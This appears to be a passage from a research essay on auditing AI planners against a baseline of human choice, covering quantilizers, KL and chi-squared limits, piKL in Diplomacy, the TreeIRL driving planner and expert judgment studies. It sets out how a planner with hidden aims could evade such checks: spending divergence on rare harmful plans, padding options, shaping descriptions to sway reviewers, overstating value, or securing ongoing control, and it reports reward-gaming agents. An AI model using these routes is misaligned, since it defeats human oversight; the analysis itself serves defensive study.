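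*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound on the KL divergence of this best-of-n method, log n − (n − 1)/n in nats. For four draws the bound is 0.92 bits, close to the exact figure of 0.89 for the flood plans. The bound can be much looser, as in an example from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) where the true divergence never exceeds one bit but the bound grows without limit as n rises.

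Each added bit requires many more samples. To concentrate on the top 1% of a base distribution, a machine has to draw about a hundred samples per answer, for a gain of at most 6.64 bits. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* doubts that this could compete with simply using a larger model. One writer, in a comment in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open question. Neither obstacle matters much when choosing among a few approved plans, because the machine can reweight the list directly, and the difficulty is instead in estimating the human probabilities accurately.

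### A small divergence is a weaker promise

A designer could instead limit the planner's KL divergence from human choice. This gives much less protection than a cap on every plan, as the flood example shows. The harm column again assumes that H does 1,000 units of harm and the other plans do none.

| How the pick is made | Chance of H | KL divergence | Picks needed for 100-to-1 evidence | Expected harm |
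|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the human rates | 1% | 0 | – | 10 |
| Always A | 0% | 1.74 bits | 4 | 0 |
| Uniform draw | 12.5% | 0.51 bits | 13 | 125 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | 4% | 1.79 bits | 4 | 40 |
| Human rates, with H raised to 4% | 4% | 0.037 bits | 180 | 40 |
| Always H | 100% | 6.64 bits | 1 | 1,000 |

The uniform draw has less than a third of the divergence of always picking A, but it does 125 units of harm, while always picking A does none. The quantilizer and the slightly tilted planner do equal harm, though their divergences differ by a factor of almost fifty. A planner whose only goal was H, under a KL limit, would use all of its permitted divergence on H and copy the humans everywhere else.

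Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL limit, however tight, guarantees nothing about the average when the base distribution is heavy-tailed, which roughly means that extreme outcomes are not rare enough to make up for their size. They study errors in a reward score, but the same mathematics applies to harm. Suppose that engineers have a one-in-a-million chance of picking a plan that does 1,000 units of harm. A planner that raises the chance to one in a thousand adds about one unit of expected harm, with a divergence of 0.0085 bits. Suppose they also have a one-in-a-trillion chance of picking a plan that does a million units. Raising that chance to one in a million also adds about one unit, but with a divergence of only 0.00002 bits. If this pattern continues with no upper limit on harm, a planner can do any amount of expected harm at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. A quantilizer with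 q = 0.25 could not make either plan more than four times as likely.

For light-tailed distributions, Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite, that the average stays close to its original value as the divergence shrinks. When they tested two reward models, which score a language model's answers, they found scores consistent with light tails. Whether harms from large engineering plans have light tails is another matter. (A KL limit can also fail because the base distribution is a faulty imitation of human choice, which is a separate problem.)

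Other measures are more sensitive to rare plans. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio r/p and subtracts one, while KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm. Always picking H gives a chi-squared divergence of 99, and always picking A gives 2.3. The first is more than forty times the second, compared with less than four times for KL divergence.

### What the quantilizer's bound assumes

The bound is only useful if the base distribution is itself safe. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 could quadruple the expected harm. That may be tolerable if the harm is small, but if careful engineers have a one-in-a-thousand chance of approving a dam that would later burst, the quantilizer could raise that chance to one in 250. Lowering q gives the planner's ranking more influence and weakens the bound in proportion. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* thinks an unsafe base distribution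 is a bigger worry than this trade-off, which seems right for human choices about unfamiliar plans.

The bound also requires that hidden harm never be negative, because one plan's hidden benefit could offset another plan's harm. Suppose H does 1,000 units of harm as before, but A, the river walls, brings 30 units of uncounted benefit. Engineers pick A 30% of the time, which lowers the average net harm of human choice by 9 units, from 10 to 1. The quantilizer never picks A, because the planner ranks it last. Its average net harm is 40 units, which is forty times the human figure instead of four times.

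Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends the bound to cover this case. If no plan's hidden benefit exceeds c, and human choice has a net hidden cost of at most k, the quantilizer's hidden cost is at most k/q + c(1 − q)/q. With the figures above, that comes to 94 units, a valid bound but a much weaker one than 4. Carey also shows that if hidden benefits are unlimited but hidden harms are not, either always taking the top-scoring option or plain imitation gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. If neither has a limit, only plain imitation offers any guarantee.

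It is debatable whether flood plans meet the assumption. Hidden harms probably exceed hidden benefits in most public works, since the people who propose a plan have a strong incentive to list its benefits. But a wetland may turn out to be worth far more than its designers claimed, and a planner that always ranked wetlands last would deprive people of that benefit without breaking any cap.

### Likely steps can make an unlikely whole

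Every step in a plan can be one that a human might well have taken, even if no human would have picked the whole plan. If a plan has twenty steps, and at each one the human would choose the same way half the time, she would produce the whole plan about once in a million tries. A quantilizer that capped each step separately, at four times its human probability, could make a ten-step plan up to about a million times more likely. The cap therefore has to apply to whole plans, which is fairly easy when a review panel has approved a list of them.

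The difficulty returns when the planner picks repeatedly. Suppose that three towns on one river each choose among the same eight plans, and that the planner's software controls the whole river if H wins in all three. That would happen once in a million times if engineers chose separately, and 64 times in a million with quantilizers at q = 0.25, so the cap on the increase rises from fourfold to 64-fold. If the towns' harms only added together, expected harm would still rise at most fourfold. The larger increase matters only when the harm comes from the combination of picks. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

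*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to chains of decisions. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly, with each action affecting the situations it faces next. The post assumes that the unknown penalty builds up step by step, and gives an algorithm whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. This covers penalties that the designer can attach to separate steps. The three towns would need a model that treats the state of the whole river as one situation.

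### Tests with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers against human demonstrations in three simple computer environments. In each, the machine received a score that only roughly matched what the designer wanted.

| Environment | What the machine was scored on | What the designer wanted | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car in a valley | Being as far right as possible | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
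| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

A learning agent trained only to raise the score found the flaw every time. The car sat on the right-hand hill and never finished, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball where it could bounce forever. The quantilizers, which imitated only the best-scoring fraction of the demonstrations, did better than the score-maximising agent in all three environments.

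The quantilizers compared less well with an imitator trained on all the demonstrations. In Hopper, a quantilizer that used the top 1% did much better than plain imitation, and those that used larger fractions did about the same as plain imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, plain imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the results when it reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines. Video Pinball was the only environment in which the bound applied, because the hidden penalty there could never turn into a benefit. There was no guarantee in Hopper, where the quantilizers did best.

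Carey notes that the quantilizers were trained networks that only approximated the rule, using a limited sample of human play. Keeping the top 1% of demonstrations leaves about 38 to learn from if there are 3,835, and about four if there are 380. In the human demonstrations for Hopper, runs that leaned forward also tended to perform well, so selecting the runs with the most lean probably selected better runs too. When the planner's ranking is only weakly related to what people want, filtering by it discards demonstrations without any benefit.

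Later experiments tested the same idea of holding a machine close to a base policy, but without quantilizers. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained agents on flawed scores in five environments, with and without penalties for departing from a base policy. Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the base policy by the designer's true measure. In a traffic simulation, the base policy followed a common model of human driving and the score rewarded average speed. Self-driving cars trained without a penalty blocked the motorway entrances so that traffic already on the road could go faster.

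The most relevant result for chains of decisions came from a simulation of diabetes treatment, in which an agent chose insulin doses and was scored with too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent could stay close to the base policy at every dose, giving only slightly less insulin each time, and still bring the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true measure in thousands, and closer to zero is better.

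| Training in the diabetes simulation | True result |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Flawed score, no penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on each dose | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on the situations reached and the doses given in them | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on the situations reached and the doses given in them | −47.6 |
| True measure used in training | −43.4 |

The penalty on each dose prevented the disaster but gained nothing over the base policy. The penalties that compared the situations the two policies reached, as well as their actions there, captured most of the possible improvement. Chi-squared often did better than KL divergence across the five environments, though the difference here is small. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no measure of step-by-step closeness can guarantee a minimum true result, whereas chi-squared closeness over the situations reached can. However,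 each figure comes from whichever penalty strength they tried scored best on the true measure, which a city using a planner could not see.

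## What do systems that pick the most human-like option gain and lose?

The experiments by Carey and by Laidlaw and colleagues kept machines close to a base policy while they learned. In some other systems, a planner produces many options, and a model of human behaviour then either picks one or makes human-like options more likely to be picked. The best evidence on the drawbacks of this approach comes from driving and board games, where researchers can compare the human-like pick with the one the planner would have made alone.

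### Choosing the most human-like way to drive

*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for self-driving cars from the company Motional. It controls only the car's speed and doesn't change lanes.

The planner first searches for good ways to drive over the next eight seconds. At each half-second step it can adjust the car's acceleration in five ways, which makes about 150 billion possible sequences. It explores a small part of them with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates one sequence at a time and spends more of its later attempts on branches that have scored well. A handwritten formula sets the scores, rewarding smooth driving close to the speed limit and heavily penalising collisions. After 400 attempts, the planner keeps about 100 candidate trajectories from the branches it has explored most.

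A neural network then scores each candidate for how human-like it is, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. Motional trained this network on 1,360 hours of expert human driving. For each recorded moment, the training procedure found the candidate closest to what the driver did and adjusted the network to score it higher. The drivers never saw the candidates, so the network learned which option most resembles human driving, which isn't quite the same as which option a person would pick from the list.

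*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes TreeIRL's predecessor, DriveIRL, which generated candidates from fixed acceleration profiles, removed unsafe ones with a filter, and scored the rest in a similar way. That filter resembles the city's review panel more than anything in TreeIRL does, because TreeIRL's search avoids collisions where it can but has no step that forbids them outright.

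The most useful comparison is between TreeIRL with and without its scorer. Without the scorer, the car takes the trajectory that the search explored most. The two versions differ in whether the handwritten formula or likeness to human driving decides the final pick.

In 7,051 simulated scenarios, the two versions had similar collision rates of about 1%. Adding the scorer made braking gentler, but it reduced the car's progress from 96% to 92% of the human driver's. It only slightly reduced the car's average error relative to the human's path, from 3.82 metres to 3.75, and it matched the timing of the human's braking less well. The benefit was clearer in 134 difficult scenarios in which another car cut in just ahead, where the scorer reduced collisions from 0.31 to 0.19 per scenario.

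Motional then tested the planners on public roads in Las Vegas, with a safety driver ready to take over.

| Road test | Search alone | DriveIRL with safety filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 115.8 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.68 | 6.76 | 17.89 |
| Miles per report of discomfort | 1.40 | 1.05 | 2.42 |
| Miles per report of driving too slowly | No reports | 2.84 | 134.2 |
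| Miles per sharp tap on the brakes | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

Picking the most human-like trajectory seems to have improved safety on the road. Safety drivers took over less than half as often as when the search chose the trajectory. A likely reason is that the handwritten formula leaves out much of what people want from a driver, and the human data supply some of what is missing.

The evidence is thin, however. The figures imply about 15 takeovers each for the search alone and TreeIRL, over different distances. The safety drivers decided when to intervene, and Tomov and colleagues found from later simulations that a substantial number of takeovers had not been needed to prevent a collision. Sharp taps on the brakes, recorded in the car's own data, were almost equally frequent in both versions. In a more detailed simulator, TreeIRL spent 5.0 seconds per run above the speed limit, compared with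 3.8 for the search alone. It may have learned to speed from people, although the earlier simulations showed less speeding with the scorer.

Without its safety filter, DriveIRL did much worse, with a takeover every 1.43 miles. It still picked the most human-like candidate, but its list included dangerous candidates and sometimes had no suitable ones. A system that picks the most human-like option therefore still needs good options and a proper review.

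### Paying a price for unusual moves

TreeIRL always takes the most human-like candidate. Another approach lets the planner depart from human behaviour but penalizes it for doing so. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents one such method, piKL, and tests it in Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. Winning is almost impossible without some cooperation, but players in the version tested can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

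piKL starts with an imitator trained on human games. On each turn it samples up to 30 of the moves that the imitator considers most likely for each player, and it searches for a strategy with the highest value of

expected result − λ × KL divergence from the imitator.

The penalty weight λ (lambda) controls how strongly the machine is penalized for departing from human play. If λ is zero, only the expected result matters. If λ is very large, the machine copies the imitator. For values in between, once the search has settled, each move's probability is proportional to the probability the imitator gives it multiplied by e^(v/λ), where v is the move's expected result.

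Suppose people would play one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rarer move is worth 0.05 more on a scale from 0 to 1. The machine plays the rarer move 10.5% of the time when λ is 1, 15% when λ is 0.1, and 94% when λ is 0.01.

Jacob and colleagues measured how human-like each version was by how often it correctly predicted the orders people gave in 226 games. They measured each version's strength by its score against six copies of the imitator.

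| Penalty weight | Likeness to human play | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone | High | Low |
| λ = 0.1 | About the same as the imitator | 1.4 times the imitator's score |
| λ = 0.001 | About 6% better than search with no penalty | About 5% better than search with no penalty |
| No penalty | Low | High |

Over part of this range, the machine could become stronger without becoming less human-like. One reason is that an imitator tends to play worse than the people it copies, and looking ahead can remove some of its blunders. A careful human also looks ahead, so a little search may bring the imitator closer to the human-choice baseline.

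The same paper found a similar pattern in Go, and in chess with existing models that predict human moves. Its Go model predicted 57.8% of professional players' moves without search, 58.5% with a moderate amount of freedom to search, and 57.1% with the most freedom tested. Beyond some point, a stronger system does play less like people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, a 2022 follow-up to piKL, also found that as λ fell, performance kept rising while accuracy at predicting human play dropped.

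Two agents built on piKL appeared in 2022. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them, Diplodocus, which combines piKL with learning from games against itself. Diplodocus assumes that other players follow human habits to varying degrees, with λ values as high as 0.1, but after the first turn it picks its own moves with λ at only 0.0001. It therefore uses human play mainly to predict the other players and to suggest moves, and human play does little to constrain its final choice.

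In a tournament of 200 games, each with one machine and six people, the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points, where an equal share would be about 14%. DORA, an agent that learned without human games, averaged 13%. The highest-rated human averaged 25% over 13 games, but Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. Three expert players judged the agents without knowing which was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

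Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) then added conversation in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Their agent, Cicero, infers the other players' intentions from what they write, plans with a form of piKL, and sends messages to support its plans. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

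These agents each played a single game, and they are now several years old. TreeIRL has since used a different method to pick human-like options on public roads.

Human-like play helps in Diplomacy partly because the other players are human. A machine that follows human conventions is easier to cooperate with and predicts people better. Drivers likewise rely on each other to behave predictably. A flood plan gains less from being human-like, because the river doesn't respond to what people expect. But residents may cooperate more readily with a plan they recognise.

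### Move 37

A system that picks the most human-like option may miss better ones, and the clearest example is from Go. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where it needed to be for AlphaGo to win.

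After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. According to a page on Google Arts & Culture, this figure came from AlphaGo's calculations, so it is a model's estimate and not a count of what people did in that position.

A chance of 1 in 10,000 scores 13.3 bits, twice the score of plan H in the flood example. A program that always played the most likely human move would never have played move 37. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 could have made the move at most four times as likely, raising its chance to 1 in 2,500.

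A penalty like piKL's might have allowed the move, depending on λ. For a 1-in-10,000 move to become as likely as one people almost always play, its expected result has to be better by about 9.2 × λ. If λ is 0.1, the move has to improve the chance of winning by 92 percentage points, which would rule out nearly any move. If λ is 0.001, an improvement of about one percentage point is enough. But the planner estimates this improvement itself, and a planner with other aims could get an unusual plan through by overstating its value, so the penalty only helps if the designer can trust the score.

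If the organisers had used human choice as a yardstick, AlphaGo could have played the move and someone could have reviewed it afterwards. The review would have been fairly easy, because AlphaGo's designers had trained it to win and the rest of the game showed that the move helped it do so. A flood plan that only one engineer in 10,000 would pick would get the same score, but reviewers would have no result that day to show whether the plan was good.

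The score can also mislead when there are many options. At move 37, a Go player has more than 300 possible moves. If 300 of them each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being played, human players would make one of them about 3% of the time. An auditor who flagged every such move would probably flag several by each human player in a long game.

Lee himself played an equally unlikely move in the fourth game. Google also gives his move 78 a 1 in 10,000 chance, and it led to his only win of the match. A rule based on AlphaGo's model of human play would have ruled out Lee's most celebrated move as well as AlphaGo's. A model of how strong players usually move can therefore be a poor guide to what an exceptional player like Lee will do after careful thought.

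People's choices can also change after they see a machine do something new. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, players of all levels have studied both moves ever since. A model trained on recent games might well give moves like these a higher probability. If so, a baseline built from games played before 2016 would now flag moves that people learned from AlphaGo as unusual for a human.

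AlphaGo first learned from expert human games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and became what Hassabis called "arguably the strongest player in history". The designers had also made other changes, so removing human games doesn't explain the whole improvement. But AlphaGo Zero showed that a machine could reach that level without human examples, and a rule that kept it close to human play would probably have held it back.

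### When the machine can't do it the human way

Human-like picks can also fail because the imitator lacks a skill that the human has. Jessica Taylor, who proposed the quantilizer, gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle that a person and a machine can both solve, though the machine can't solve it the way the person does. If the machine learns to fill in the grid by imitating the person, it will usually get the puzzle wrong.

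A quantilizer is not much help here. Suppose the imitator produces the correct grid once in a million attempts. With q = 0.25, the quantilizer raises that to at most four in a million. Solving the puzzle reliably would require a q of about one in a million, which could also make any other grid a million times more likely. A weak KL penalty would let the machine solve the puzzle, but Taylor points out that there would be little guarantee that it was solving it as a human would.

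The problem is less severe when the task is to pick from an approved set. The planner has already written the plans, and the panel has rejected those it found a fault in, so even an imitator that understood nothing would pick one of the eight approved plans.

But the imitator could predict the engineer's picks poorly. Suppose she would reject plan E, the storage tunnels, after working through the groundwater figures, but the imitator can't do the same calculation. It might give E a high probability because E's summary resembles those of plans engineers have picked before. A planner that rightly avoided E would then appear to be steering, even though the engineer would have avoided it too.

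### Why these domains are favourable

Picking the most human-like option suits driving and board games because people are skilled at them and have left detailed records of what they did. The options are also familiar. Most of TreeIRL's candidates are ways of speeding up or slowing down that any experienced driver has used, and piKL considers only moves that are likely under its model of human play. That restriction helps keep piKL's play recognisably human, but it might exclude a move like AlphaGo's move 37.

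Results also come back quickly in driving and Diplomacy. A safety driver can react to a bad trajectory within seconds, and a game of Diplomacy under the tournament's rules took a few hours. Jacob and colleagues could therefore find out how much human likeness to aim for by playing 700 games with each version of their system, including several values of λ. A city that wanted to tune its planner the same way would have to build flood defences, wait decades for a severe flood, and then try again with a different λ.

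## What would people pick among plans they do not understand?

Drivers and Diplomacy players understand their options, but a very capable planner may offer the city plans that nobody there understands. It is less clear what a careful human's pick would be worth then. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in March 2026 when discussing approval-directed agents, which take whichever action they expect their overseer to rate highest. He imagines an AI working on futuristic nanotechnology and deciding whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", an invented piece of jargon. Neither a present-day supervisor nor a model that had learned to imitate her would know what it meant. An AI that relied on either of them to judge its ideas could hardly get beyond what the supervisor already knows.

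The difficulty grows with the planner's ability. People use a very capable planner because it finds plans they would have missed, and many of those plans will rest on ideas they don't know. The city also has the most reason to worry about the aims of such planners. If the engineer had to choose among eight techniques she had never heard of, she would still pick one, an imitator might predict which, and an auditor could turn the prediction into a score in bits. That score would look just like the one for plan H, even though her choice might have been arbitrary.

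One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that people face the same limit when they work for other people. The cleverest people, such as the mathematicians John von Neumann and Terence Tao, may have chosen mathematics partly because others can check a proof, whereas few can judge a philosophy or a long-range strategy. Byrnes thought they chose it partly for this reason and partly because they enjoy it.

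Plans that nobody understands can still pass review. Suppose the city's next planner proposes eight ways of treating the riverbed so that it carries floodwater faster, using chemistry that no engineer has studied. The panel can check each plan's price, legality and performance in a test channel without knowing why it works, much as regulators have approved drugs before anyone could explain how they worked. One of the eight, plan R, requires the planner to recalculate the treatment every month for as long as the city uses it.

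### A poor pick can still be independent

Byrnes presents his example as a problem of capability. He calls it an "alignment tax", meaning performance that a designer gives up for safety. The city would give up performance in the same way if it followed the engineer's pick as a rule, because it would have to live with whatever she chose.

If the city uses her pick only as a baseline, the pick has to be independent of the planner's aims but doesn't have to be wise, just as the control group in a drug trial doesn't have to receive a good treatment.

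We can test for independence by keeping the eight plans as they are and imagining that a planner with different aims had presented them. If the engineer would still make the same pick, or the same spread of picks, the planner's aims have not affected her choice. (A planner with different aims would probably have proposed different plans too, which is a separate way to steer her.) Whether she passes this test depends on what she bases her choice on when she can't follow the plans.

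### She may still have a preference of her own

The engineer can know things that matter without understanding the chemistry. In Byrnes's example, Alex is honest partly because he admires Hugh, who values honesty. When Alex thinks of a plan to deceive someone, he imagines Hugh's disapproval and drops it. Byrnes adds in the comments that a string theorist could admire a cartoon character in the same way. The character could not assess a paper on string theory, but the theorist's pride in living up to the character can still affect how he behaves.

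Similarly, the engineer can see that plan R gives the planner a permanent job and that another plan closes the river to boats for a year. If she chooses for those reasons, she is acting on her own informed preference about part of the plan.

Experts' own work also influences what they choose. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI models had generated from the puzzles in the scientists' own recent preprints. The 6,749 participants were more willing to adopt a hypothesis if it resembled their own. They thought such hypotheses more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel. A hypothesis's chance of being true mattered about two and a half times as much to them as its novelty.

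The scientists' taste may be too conservative, which would make their picks less wise. But they had it before any AI wrote them a hypothesis, so it doesn't threaten the independence of their picks unless a planner learns to imitate the work of whoever is choosing.

### She may have no preference at all

When nothing a careful human understands separates the plans, her pick will be close to random. Experts' choices between research proposals are sometimes close to random too. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience judged pairs of proposals, one written by a language model and one drawn from a published paper. They were unanimous on 5% to 12% of the pairs. Three people choosing at random among the first proposal, the second and a tie would be unanimous 11% of the time.

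An expert's rating of the same idea can also change over time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea from 0 to 10 on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. The typical error in a single rating was 1.6 points. If such errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a researcher who on average rates one idea one point above another will still score it lower about a third of the time. Neither the order of the ideas nor the quality of the immediately preceding ones had a significant effect, so presentation probably wasn't the main cause of the errors.

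Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, compared experts' choices with actual results. They took pairs of methods from published AI papers and asked which method in each pair had done better on standard tests. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs selected for difficulty, and their majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%). The descriptions of the methods did contain usable information, because a language model the researchers had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 64.4% right.

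Individual specialists agreed with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time. If each person's own vote counts towards the majority, five people tossing coins would agree with it about 69% of the time. So the specialists' choices look mostly like noise, with perhaps a small shared leaning.

A near-random pick works surprisingly well as a baseline. If the engineer is equally likely to pick any of the eight riverbed plans, each has a 12.5% chance and scores 3 bits. An auditor who suspected that a planner always picks plans like R would need only three such picks to reach odds of 100 to 1. The baseline also stays independent of the planner, because the planner can't influence a random choice.

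However, the baseline now has the same faults as a lottery. A planner that always picked the best plan, for good reasons that only it understood, would score the same 3 bits as one that always picked R. Padding also works again. If the engineer can't follow the chemistry, ten versions of R look to her like ten different plans, so the planner can raise R's share of the baseline by writing more versions.

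### She may go by the description

The damaging case is when the engineer's preference depends on features of the text, such as its length, its tidiness or a familiar phrase, because whoever writes the description controls those features. Suppose that 60% of the time she would pick the riverbed plan with the plainest description, and the planner gives R that description. This raises R's probability under the baseline from 12.5% to 60%, so the score misses steering done through the description. A planner that always picks R now scores 0.74 bits instead of 3, and one that picks R 60% of the time and otherwise matches her probabilities for the other plans scores zero.

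Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested how people judge AI-written plans for answering arithmetic and trivia questions. For each of 300 questions, participants saw two plans and said which they expected to help them more. They then had three minutes to work through one of the two, chosen at random. The 126 participants made 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts. Balepur and colleagues used people's speed and accuracy, adjusted for skill, to work out which plan had actually helped more.

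The majority preferred the more helpful plan in 52% of the arithmetic pairs and 56% of the trivia pairs, where chance would give 50%. Participants were also not choosing the plans that suited them personally, since they did about as well with a plan they had rejected as with the one they wanted.

People preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps, and in trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question. Simple features like these accounted for 12% to 14% of the variation in preference but at most 5% of the variation in helpfulness. In one trivia pair, the main difference was whether people had to look for the director Andrew Stanton's "major films" or his "biggest box office hit". People preferred the second wording, which led several of them to a page about one of his flops. In one arithmetic pair, everyone preferred a neatly structured plan that led to the wrong answer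 over a correct plan with a redundant last step.

Features like these left most of the variation in preference unexplained, but they can still affect a plan's score, since doubling its chance under the baseline lowers the score by a full bit. The plans in the experiment were also short enough for anyone to follow. An engineer who understands less of a plan's substance will probably rely more on surface features, although the experiment didn't test that.

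The other evidence comes from plans that were much harder to judge. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took research ideas that experts had already rated. Human researchers had written some of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the rest. They recruited 43 researchers, randomly assigned each an idea on a topic they had chosen, and had them carry it out and write a short paper, which took 103 hours on average. Then 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from. The scores run from 1 to 10.

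| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Anyone who picked by the first set of scores would have favoured the AI's ideas. The AI's ideas lost that advantage once people had tried them, because their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The human ideas finished slightly ahead, though with 43 projects that difference could be chance.

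Some of the early enthusiasm for the AI ideas came from promised studies that were never run. One idea had impressed reviewers by proposing a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money, and reviewers then marked the project down for having no human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost a planned human study in this way, and no human-written ideas did. Removing those six didn't change the overall result, so such promises explain only part of the enthusiasm. Nobody had designed the AI to sway reviewers, but its proposals still gained an advantage that their results didn't support.

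An auditor can't easily tell a surface preference from an informed one by looking at the picks. Both are consistent, and a whole panel may share either. Wen and colleagues found that experts were often misled when the more mathematically complex of two methods was the worse one, and five engineers with that weakness would agree with one another. The city could instead have someone other than the planner describe the same plans and see whether the picks change. This needs a writer who understands the plans, which for the riverbed chemistry the city may not have. (Deliberate attempts to sway the person choosing raise further problems, which belong with the planner's control over the options.)

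### More time

The engineer could spend longer on the plans. The specialists in Wen and colleagues' study took about nine minutes over each pair, so their poor results don't show how they would have done with a week. But some faults can't be seen in a written plan, however long someone studies it. After the projects in Si and colleagues' study were complete, reviewers complained of weak results, missing comparisons with rival methods, and heavy computing requirements. Reviewers who saw only the ideas had rarely raised the last two problems and could only guess at the results. The work that exposed these problems took the researchers about 4,400 hours in total.

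This suggests giving the engineer trials as well as reading time. The city could treat a short stretch of a minor stream with each chemical and let her choose based on the results. Trials would help with both wisdom and independence, because how the water responds doesn't depend on who wrote the description. But they could take years, and they can't cover plans whose effects appear only at full scale or can't be undone.

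People may also not use all the time they have to check a plan. According to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, organisations may find it harder and more costly to motivate careful oversight as AI systems become more reliable. An engineer who has found nothing wrong with the planner's last forty plans will be tempted to skim the next one, and if she does, she will judge it by how it looks on the surface.

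### AI assistants that explain the plans

An assistant could explain the chemistry to her in terms she knows, but she might adopt its opinion along with its explanation. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 evaluators screen 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI than those who worked alone. Evaluators who saw the written reasons followed the recommendations more often than those who saw only the recommendations, but their decisions were no better.

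Both groups with AI help still did better than the people working alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a later version of the research, in which only recommendations given without reasons improved decisions. The written reasons made evaluators reject more ideas that an independent panel of experts wanted to advance. The researchers attribute this to people reading persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

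For the baseline, the assistant's independence from the planner matters more than the quality of its advice. Using an assistant from another company may not be enough. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) collected four one-page plans for each of eight research projects, one by a human researcher and three by AI models. Four senior physicists and two newer AI models then rated all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

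| Reviewer | Average for human plans | Average for AI plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four physicists | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

The physicists showed no overall preference between human and AI plans, while both AI reviewers rated the AI plans almost a full point higher. The gap appeared for plans by models from three different companies, so bias towards one company's models doesn't explain it. Nobody carried out the projects, and the AI reviewers may have been right. But if the engineer's assistant favours the same features in a plan as the planner does, its advice will move the baseline towards the planner's picks, and the resulting agreement will come from what the assistant and planner both favour, not from the engineer's own judgment.

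Surface features may sway assistants at least as much as they sway people. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the same simple features accounted for 12% to 14% of the variation in people's preferences and 37% to 58% of the variation in AI models' preferences. Those models date from around 2024, and newer ones may do better.

If the planner explains its own plans, the engineer may become more confident without judging them any better. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a small exploratory study, found signs that letting a model refine its plan increased people's trust but not their accuracy in judging whether the plan was correct. It would be more cautious to have a separate assistant answer the engineer's factual questions, such as who will operate the treatment in ten years, and make no recommendation, though she would then have to know what to ask.

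### Splitting a plan into parts she can judge

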